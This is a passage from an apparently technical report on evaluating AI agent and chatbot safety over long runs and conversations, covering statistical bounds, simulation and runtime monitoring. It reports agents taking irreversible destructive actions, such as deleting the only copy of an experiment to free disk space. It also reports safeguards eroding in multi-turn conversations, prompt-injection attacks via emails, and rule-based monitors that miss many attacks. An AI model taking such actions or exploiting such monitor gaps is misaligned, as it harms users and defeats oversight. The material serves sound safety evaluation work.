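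The half-life is still a useful starting point for a particular task because it shows how quickly a small constant risk adds up. But its rule that doubling the task's length squares the success rate holds only if the failure rate stays constant throughout the task. If Zhao's estimates for the leading models are right, even that rule is too optimistic for them.

Zhao is right that the combined curve can't show whether an agent becomes safer during a run, though the evidence that it becomes less safe is still tentative. Suppose an operator wants to relax supervision once an agent has completed 100 steps without an error. This is reasonable in the earlier mixture of safe and risky tasks, because the agent is then probably working on a safe task. But if the operator knows the task is risky, the chance of an error at the next step is still 2%, so the 100 steps without an error don't justify relaxing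 supervision.

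## What measurements of long runs and conversations found

METR's data did not settle whether agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Other researchers have measured long runs more directly. Most recorded whether the agent completed its task, and only a few recorded whether it did anything unsafe.

### Success on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and ran each model three times per task in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 runs in total. The table shows success rates in the simpler set-up.

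| Time a person needs | Average of ten models | GLM-4.5 Air | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 94.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 89.9% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 78.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 34.3% |

A score on short tasks is a poor basis for choosing an agent for long ones. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of the ten models on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were about one point apart on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest.

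Khanal and colleagues argue that as tasks get longer, success rates fall faster than they would if errors were independent. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which had a 75.8% success rate on the shortest tasks. They treat tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long, so if errors were independent, its success rate on them would be 0.758 to the power 4, or 33.0%. The measured rate was 22.2%.

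Their data don't support this as a general claim. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on these tasks. A factor of four also underestimates the difference in length, because the longer tasks take a person at least 30 minutes and the shortest take at most five. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19%, slightly below its actual result.

The decline may mean that the longer tasks are harder, since each group contains different tasks. Average success was slightly higher on the longest tasks than on the next longest, which a build-up of errors alone could not produce. Human time is also a rough measure of an agent's work. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, software results fell from 0.90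 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document results fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. They see this as a sign that one error leads to another. But errors have had little time to build up that early, so long tasks being harder from the start would explain the increase at least as well.

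### The same kind of task at several lengths

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) avoided this problem by using artificial tasks and changing only the number of steps. The study covers nine mostly older models and 10,664 runs. In the task most like an agent's work, the model follows a hidden chain by looking up one item at a time, and each lookup reveals which item to look up next.

The table compares the half-life prediction, in which doubling the length squares the success rate, with the results for the three models that did best at eight lookups.

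| Model | Success with 8 lookups | Predicted success with 16 | Actual success with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

All the published success rates for this task are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on 15 runs. With so few runs, DeepSeek-V3's shortfall could be chance, but the other two models' shortfalls are too large for that. A mixture of easy and hard chains can't explain those two shortfalls either, because it would make the failure rate appear to fall with length. The failure rate on this task therefore seems to rise with length for those two models.

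The cause is less clear. Across all the tasks, 21% of runs contained a reply that the software could not read as a valid action, and such replies became more common as tasks got longer. Some agents may have known which item to look up but failed because of a formatting mistake. In other tasks, Mittal shortened the record of earlier steps that the model could see, and success fell faster with task length than it had with the full record. This suggests that long text is not the main problem, although the shortened record may have left out information that the model needed.

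Mittal's other evidence for a rising failure rate is weaker. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. The loss of easy runs can't explain this, because every run has both a first and a last third. But the figures include steps taken after the first error, and agents rarely recovered from one, so the share could fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant. For example, if each step had a 3% chance of going wrong and every step after the first error were wrong too, the share of correct steps in 30-step runs would fall from 85% in the first third to 46% in the last.

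The study's projections for real work are also doubtful. Mittal starts from an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of 100. Compounding 0.61 over eight steps gives about 2%, and over 100 steps almost zero. Averaging over models and tasks that vary widely in reliability could produce the published figures, because the most reliable cases would account for nearly all the successes on long tasks.

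### What happens after a first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the steps of 2,518 runs on more realistic tasks, in which agents repaired software, operated computers through a terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake, if any, in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution.

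After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. Mistakes also clustered:

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely correct the first mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. The clustering of mistakes fits this view, but differences between tasks could explain part of it. The computer-use runs averaged 31 steps. With a 5.3% chance of a mistake after each correct step, only about 18% of runs of that length would contain no mistakes, but 55% of the computer-use runs contained none. Differences in run length probably account for only part of this gap, so mistakes seem to be concentrated in certain runs, perhaps those with hard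 tasks. One wrong step may then predict another without causing it, because both come from a hard task.

About 45% of all runs contained a first mistake, and 31% contained one and then failed. Halving the number of runs with a mistake would reduce that 31% to about 15%, and doubling the recovery rate would reduce it to about 17%, so the figures don't show that correcting mistakes matters more than avoiding them. In another 588 runs, 43% of all failures, the annotators could not identify any one mistake as the first.

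Language models judged whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. But the total number of mistakes rose between those thirds, so agents may have made as many new mistakes late in a run as early on.

Agents recovered from a first mistake and completed the task in roughly three-quarters of software runs but in fewer than a fifth of computer-use runs. Within each field, agents that noticed the mistake recovered barely more often than those that did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the fields to feedback, since a failing test reveals a software error even if the agent overlooked it. This is plausible, but they did not test the same tasks with and without feedback, and they describe their findings on recovery as provisional.

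### Unsafe runs that complete the task

Rahman and colleagues also looked for harm, including in runs that completed the task. In one run that counted as a success on the benchmark, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation.

Two language models judged which actions were unsafe. The main judge flagged 65 actions, 75% of which were irreversible. Annotators had marked 54% of the 65 as correct steps, so a per-step score based on their labels would miss more than half of the flagged actions.

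Of the about 1,150 runs that completed the task, between 3 and 14 (0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on the judge. The task failure rate does not reflect these actions, because all of these runs count as successes. The large disagreement between the judges also shows that a safety benchmark needs a precise definition of a violation.

### Safeguards in conversations

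A single chatbot reply can be a safety failure, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI gave no figures.

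In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) measured this kind of failure in medical conversations. In each of 500 scenarios, a person with a serious condition says they will treat themselves, asks for help with medication, and then sends two follow-up messages. The researchers tested eight models on every scenario, for a total of 4,000 conversations. They counted a reply as unsafe if it gave medication guidance that would help the person carry out the plan.

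The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first reply, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations, so testing only the first reply would greatly understate the risk. Combining the three rates as if they were independent would give 87%, which is too high because unsafe replies tend to occur in the same conversations.

The chance of a first unsafe reply fell between the second reply and the third. Among the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 53.7% had an unsafe second reply. Among those that still had no unsafe reply, 16.6% had an unsafe third one. The rate may have fallen because the most vulnerable conversations had already failed. The wording of the follow-up also mattered. The 53.7% is an average over several kinds of message, with rates from 21.5% to 79.9%. The study therefore shows that a safe first reply is weak evidence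 that later ones will be safe, but it does not show that length itself causes the failures.

Comparing models by their first replies alone could also rank them in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe first reply in 25.8% of conversations, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But Gemini gave at least one unsafe reply out of three in 97.2% of conversations, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate over all three replies, at 35.6%.

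A language model labelled the replies, and two physicians checked a sample of 400 conversations. The physicians found an unsafe reply in 70.5% of the sample, while the model found one in 66.0%, so the published rates are probably slightly too low. These rates don't measure how common unsafe replies are in ordinary use, because every scenario involved a serious condition and a stated plan to self-treat.

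Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested much longer exchanges. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. They used three open models and two requests, and generated 2,500 long conversations for each combination. The range of results across the six combinations was:

| Position in the conversation | Safe replies |
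|---|---|
| First reply | 85–100% |
| Sixth reply | 38–61% |
| 51st reply | 15–44% |

The 51st reply was unsafe in 56% to 85% of the long conversations, so at least that share contained an unsafe reply. The true share may be much higher, because other conversations may have included an unsafe reply earlier, even though their 51st was safe.

Every conversation continued to the end, so the loss of easy conversations can't explain the decline. The user's messages didn't become more openly harmful either, since an automatic classifier judged more of them safe as the conversations went on, although it may have missed indirect requests. Like Mittal's figures, these include replies after the first failure, so they don't show whether a conversation that has stayed safe for 50 replies is more likely to fail at the next one. The labels also came from a classifier that nobody checked against human judgement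 in this study.

Other tests found a similar decline in safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which covers medical conversations in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that accept images, using dialogues of up to eight turns, and found more harmful replies in the longer ones. Reminding the models of their safety policies during the dialogue helped.

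OpenAI has since reported progress in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Error rates on such difficult cases do not represent ordinary use, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes about similar tests. OpenAI does not specify whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If it refers to replies and failures are independent, only about 36% of conversations with 20 replies would be free of failures.

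OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in long conversations, with safe responses improving by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how much risk remains. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

The same update addresses harm that builds up over several conversations. ChatGPT can now receive short notes about earlier signs of danger. These notes serve a similar purpose to a running total carried over between an agent's runs. With the default model at the time, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

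### Repeated attempts

An agent's success rate on single attempts does not show how consistent it is. Khanal and colleagues cite earlier results from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be only 2%. The model must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

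Someone attacking an agent, for example by hiding malicious instructions in an email, needs to succeed only once. If 1% of single attempts succeed, 100 independent attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of success, but repeated attempts could add nothing if the agent is vulnerable only in certain situations. Developers therefore need to repeat each attack and report the success rate after one attempt and after many.

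### What a benchmark should report

A per-step score should come with four other figures. The examples in the table are from *TAF-MED*, where 47.5% of all replies were unsafe.

| Figure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with any violation | Runs with at least one violation, divided by all runs | 71.6% of conversations |
| Step of the first violation | For each step, first violations divided by the runs that reached it without one | After a safe first reply, 53.7% at the second reply and 16.6% at the third |
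| Recovery rate | Runs that return to safe behaviour after a violation, divided by runs with a violation | 20% of conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one |
| Results by run length | The other three figures, separately for short and long runs | None, because all conversations had three replies |

The recovery rate should not cancel out the violation, because a safe third reply does not retract unsafe advice in the second. For agents, the benchmark should also separate violations that the agent reversed from those that nobody could reverse.

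The figures for the first violation can be combined even if some runs end earlier than others. Let $n_j$ be the number of runs that reach step $j$ without a violation, and $d_j$ the number that have their first violation there. The estimated share of runs still free of violations after step $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{j=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Of the 2,915 *TAF-MED* conversations with a safe first reply, 1,565 failed at the second reply, and 224 of the remaining 1,350 failed at the third. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the shares that did not fail at each step, 0.463 and 0.834, which gives 0.386. So 61.4% of conversations with a safe start later became unsafe.

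*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used this method on 84,540 runs of eight models. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. The study tests consistency, not safety, but it shows why the timing of failures is useful. About 6% of agents took the small reward at the start, and 18% had taken it by the end. If the rate had stayed at 6% per step, about 72% would have taken it by the end. The rate probably fell because the agents most prone to take the reward did so early, leaving those more likely to wait. The later steps were not easier, since the choice was the same at every step.

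The method assumes that runs that end early would have been as risky, had they continued, as the runs that did continue. This assumption is often wrong for agents, because easy tasks take fewer steps, so the late steps come mainly from hard tasks. A benchmark should therefore report results separately by task type as well as by run length.

Finding the first violation is also difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in a failed run. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A benchmark that uses a language model to locate the first violation should check the model's answers against human labels. A monitor can find the step directly if the rule is formal, such as one that requires approval before payment.

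A benchmark should report how many planned runs it completed at each length. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks but before the long ones. The missing runs raised the models' apparent success rates by up to 15%.

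## Testing whether a sequence requirement is met

A benchmark reports how often violations occurred in its own runs. To decide whether a system meets a requirement, testers need to know how high the true rate could be, given those results. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Fix the unit.** If the requirement limits failures per window, per run or per hour, the test has to count the same thing.
2. **Record whole sequences.** Testers save every step in order, with labels that identify the same pedestrian or payee throughout.
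3. **Choose the statistic and the number of runs in advance.** The statistic might be the share of runs with any violation, or the share of bad windows.
4. **Compute an upper bound** on the true rate, usually at 95% confidence.
5. **Compare the bound with the limit.** The system passes only if the bound, and not just the measured rate, is within the limit.

### The rule of three

If $n$ independent runs contain no violation, the 95% upper bound on the run-level risk is about $3/n$. The reasoning starts from the chance of $n$ clean runs, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the true risk is $p$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

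$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a limit of 1 violation in 10,000 runs is met takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. If one violation occurs, the test needs about 47,000 runs in total, and if two occur, it needs about 63,000.

Good systems can fail this test. A system with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 30,000 runs. Repeating the test until the system passes doesn't solve this, because a system exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time and so has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

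The rule also assumes that testers recognise every violation. In *SafetyDrift*, a judge that looked at one action at a time caught only 20 of 38 violating runs. With a judge like that, 30,000 apparently clean runs would support a limit of only about 1 in 5,300.

Finally, the runs have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 100 tasks 300 times each gives 30,000 runs, but if some kinds of task always cause a violation, the rule of three has to be applied to the 100 tasks instead of the runs. The bound on the share of such tasks is then 3%.

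### Overlapping windows

A recording of 1,000 frames contains 996 five-frame windows. If none of them exceeds the error budget, the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of bad windows.

But neighbouring windows share four of their five frames, and at ten frames per second the whole recording lasts 100 seconds. The car may have met only five pedestrians in that time. With five independent encounters, the exact bound on the proportion that contain a bad window is 45%. The proportion of bad windows could be nearly as high, because a detector that never recognises a certain kind of pedestrian will produce a bad result in every window of an encounter with one.

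### Resampling whole encounters

When some windows are bad, testers can resample the encounters to see how much the result depends on which pedestrians the car happened to meet. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 pedestrians for 54 frames each, which gives 50 windows per encounter and 5,000 in total. In three encounters it misses the pedestrian for ten frames in a row, and it makes no other mistakes. Each streak makes 12 windows bad, so 36 windows are bad in total, or 0.72%, which is below the 1% limit used in SMIRK's specification.

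To resample by encounter, a program does the following:

1. It draws 100 encounters at random from the 100 recorded ones, putting each back after drawing it. Some encounters appear several times and others not at all.
2. It calculates the share of bad windows in this new set.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results.
4. It takes the value that 95% of the results do not exceed.

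In this example, 92% of the new sets contain five or fewer bad encounters and 97% contain six or fewer. The bound therefore corresponds to six bad encounters, or 72 bad windows.

| Method | 95% upper bound on bad windows | Meets the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 5,000 windows as independent | 0.95% | Yes |
| Resample whole encounters | 1.44% | No |
| Exact bound on bad encounters, with 12 bad windows in each | 1.8% | No |

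The last row shows that resampling can also give too low a bound when only a few encounters are bad. If none are bad, no resampled set contains a bad encounter and the bound is zero, so testers need the rule of three instead.

The encounter may also be too small a unit to resample. If the 100 encounters involved only ten people, or all took place on one foggy afternoon, testers should resample people or days instead.

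### Success in all of k trials

Some benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds in all of $k$ trials of a task, a measure known as pass^k. The estimate extends Zhao's count of successful pairs to groups of $k$ runs. For $y$ successes in $n$ runs, it is

$$\binom{y}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With seven successes in eight runs and $k = 4$, the estimate is 35/70, or 50%. Raising the measured success rate of 7/8 to the fourth power would give 59%, but estimates made this way are too high on average.

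METR's time horizons are shorter when agents must succeed repeatedly. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

For a safety requirement, a success is a run without a violation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they produced only their most likely reply. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, so Llama was safe in all 10,000 trials for only 26% of the requests.

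A perfect score with a small $k$ is weak evidence. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of eight on a task, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 31%.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in 100 million hours

The York lane-centring study started from a limit of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and the software could not change during that time.

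Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument for systems such as flight controls. They also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, a curve fitted to six fixes predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in ten hours. Finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

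Road testing has the same problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that automated cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. According to GlobalSpec, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Engineers therefore supplement testing with other methods, each of which replaces some of the missing test time with an assumption.

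### Dividing a rare failure into likelier parts

A small probability may be the product of larger ones that are easier to measure. In the stopped-car example, the factors were exposure, misperception rate and crash rate.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) does something similar for agents. In its example, a dangerous task has four milestones that an agent has to pass in order. Testers start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails all 40 times. At 97.5% confidence, these failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, because $0.912^{40}$ is about 2.5%. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper bound of 8.8% on that chance.

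In deployment, the agent may try many times, so the risk depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose the chance of ever completing the task must stay below 1%, and each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports only 10, because any four successes complete the task, even if they aren't consecutive.

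These guarantees assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption. If one piece of knowledge lets the agent pass all four milestones, the bound on completing the task returns to 8.8%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites 2026 work that avoids the problem by sampling whole conversations and calculating a binomial interval for the share that contain a catastrophic reply. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) suggests martingale bounds, which allow each step to depend on earlier ones, as a partial remedy.

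Testers can also divide a failure by severity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply. Their program starts with random prompts, keeps the share that produced the longest replies, generates variants whose replies are at least as long, and repeats. If it keeps 10% in each of three rounds, and 20% of the final prompts reach the target length, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. The program builds its prompts from randomly chosen word fragments, so the estimate does not show how often real users would get such replies.

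### Simulation

Simulation can supply far more test hours than real operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up and the program that checks the results can be trusted, rather than whether there was enough testing.

To account for this doubt, Cleaveland and colleagues compute an upper bound on risk in a simple simulator, then raise it according to how much runs in the real system, or in a more detailed simulator, differ from those in the simple simulator. Measuring that difference still requires some runs of the real system.

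OpenAI can compare a chatbot's simulated behaviour with its behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This behaviour was predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and occurred in 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

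Each prediction covers a single reply, so it does not directly give the risk of a whole conversation. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it.

### Testing rare conditions on purpose

Testers can run more tests in the conditions where failures are most likely, then weight the results by how often those conditions occur in real use. For example, a team might film half of its encounters at dusk, even though only 5% of real encounters happen then, and give the dusk results a weight of 5% in the final estimate.

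Angell and colleagues apply this idea, called importance sampling, to a model's replies. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely. Each harmful reply then counts according to how likely the original model was to write it. Suppose 10 of 500 replies are harmful, and each was 200 times likelier under the altered model. The estimate for the original model is

$$\frac{10}{500} \times \frac{1}{200} = 10^{-4}$$

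The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single replies.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on failure-prone questions instead of harmful replies. It reports a standard error of about 1% of the estimated failure rate for models that fail on 0.01% to 0.1% of questions. Both methods can underestimate the risk if the altered sampling rarely produces some type of failure.

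### Redundancy

Another approach is to run several systems and let them vote. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million executions and run once per second. If their failures are independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the probability of two failing together is about $10^{-8}$ per hour. If the failures are not independent, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

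Testing cannot settle whether the programs fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a joint failure should happen about once in several billion hours. Even if joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not show one. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program and found that joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* warns of a similar problem when several safeguards rely on the same language model, because one weakness may defeat them all.

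### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller test

A chatbot may receive a million times more queries after release than during testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that the test was too small to reveal. Their method uses the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful reply even if every reply in the test was safe. It works as follows:

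1. Collect a set of test queries, for example 1,000, of the same kind as those expected in deployment.
2. For each query, estimate the probability $p$ of a harmful reply, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
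5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in $n$, where $n$ is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of the $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. In the following illustration, the factor is two-thirds:

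| Number of queries | Chance that the most dangerous one produces a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in the whole deployment. This is the run-level formula from earlier, except that each query has its own probability:

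$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using queries that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful reply, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

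These forecasts are useful warnings, but they cannot take the place of the upper bound in step 4 of the test procedure, because they come without a margin of error. They can also go wrong in several ways:

- **Few data points.** The line depends on ten queries, so a different test set can give a different forecast.
- **Unseen kinds of query.** If one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works every time, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including it. A deployment of 100,000 would contain about two.
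- **Changing use.** The method assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt to the model.
- **Substitute measures.** Most of the experiments calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A model can give the same instructions in many other words.

Angell and colleagues address the last problem by estimating the probability of any harmful reply. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly affect this probability. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of replying harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with a reworded version.

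They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But the requests were 25 versions each of 309 originals and were split at random, so nearly every original had versions in both parts. The test shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests. To test it on new kinds of request, researchers would have to keep all versions of an original in the same part, just as testers of a detector have to keep all frames of an encounter together.

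## Monitoring in use and acting when the budget is spent

Tests before release can miss failures that appear only in use, so operators have to keep checking afterwards. A monitor can compare each run with formal rules as it happens, and statistical methods can show whether the overall error rate is rising. Operators also have to decide in advance what to do when a run breaks a rule or errors exceed the budget.

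### Five rules on recorded agent runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how well general rules detect attacks on agents. They replayed published recordings rather than running agents, and checked the recordings with MonPoly, a program that compares a trace with temporal-logic rules.

Most of the recordings came from two collections. AgentDojo has benign runs and runs in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC has 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step.

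Each of the five rules requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending or sharing data
- changing a device or a setting

| Recordings | Runs in which at least one rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Benign AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
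| Unsafe records in R-Judge, a third collection | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe records in R-Judge | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The rules did poorly on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records contain harmful text, such as bad advice or leaked private information, which a rule about tool calls can't recognise. The AgentDojo results were not peculiar to GPT-4o, which is an old model. Across 22 models, the rules flagged between 48% and 92% of successful attacks and between 17% and 35% of benign runs.

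False alarms are the main obstacle to using these rules. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, ten of which are successful attacks. The rules would catch about seven of the attacks and flag about 2,930 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

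A warning can prevent harm only if it comes before the harmful call takes effect. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call ahead. In 17.7%, a rule fired at that call, which is early enough if the monitor checks calls before they take effect. In the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired.

Some of those early warnings may have been false alarms that happened to come before the attack. In an attacked run the agent is also doing the user's legitimate task, and the rules often fire on legitimate steps.

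The results also depend on how the monitor recognises a risky action. It searched tool names for words such as "delete" or "transfer". Across four ways of sorting the tools into the five kinds, the monitor flagged between 26% and 44% of benign runs.

Replaying recorded runs is a fair way to measure detection, because for safety rules the verdict on a finished run matches the one a live monitor would have reached. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* proves this for its own rules. But a replay can't show what an agent would do after a monitor blocks it.

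### What the recordings left out

The five rules are meant to depend on history, so that a transfer is allowed only after an approval. But the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, and only 6 of the 483 STAC chains contain a call that looks like one. Without approvals, "no transfer without earlier approval" forbids all transfers, so the rule checks only the type of action, which a list of keywords could do just as well.

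AgentDojo's banking tasks show the effect most clearly, because attackers and legitimate users both want the agent to move money. On these tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs.

The three collections record the order of calls but not their times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits, such as one that lets data leave only within 24 hours of consent. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the rule works as intended, but not how many real violations it would catch.

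A better analysis of the AgentDojo recordings would not recover the missing approvals, because the user sends one message at the start and never has a chance to approve a proposed action. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user replies throughout. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. However, those runs have no attack labels, so they can't be used to measure detection.

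### More specific rules and better records

Two narrower rules use information that the recordings do contain. One flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The other flags an email only if its recipient has never appeared in a directory-style entry, such as a calendar invitation.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
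|---|---|---|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
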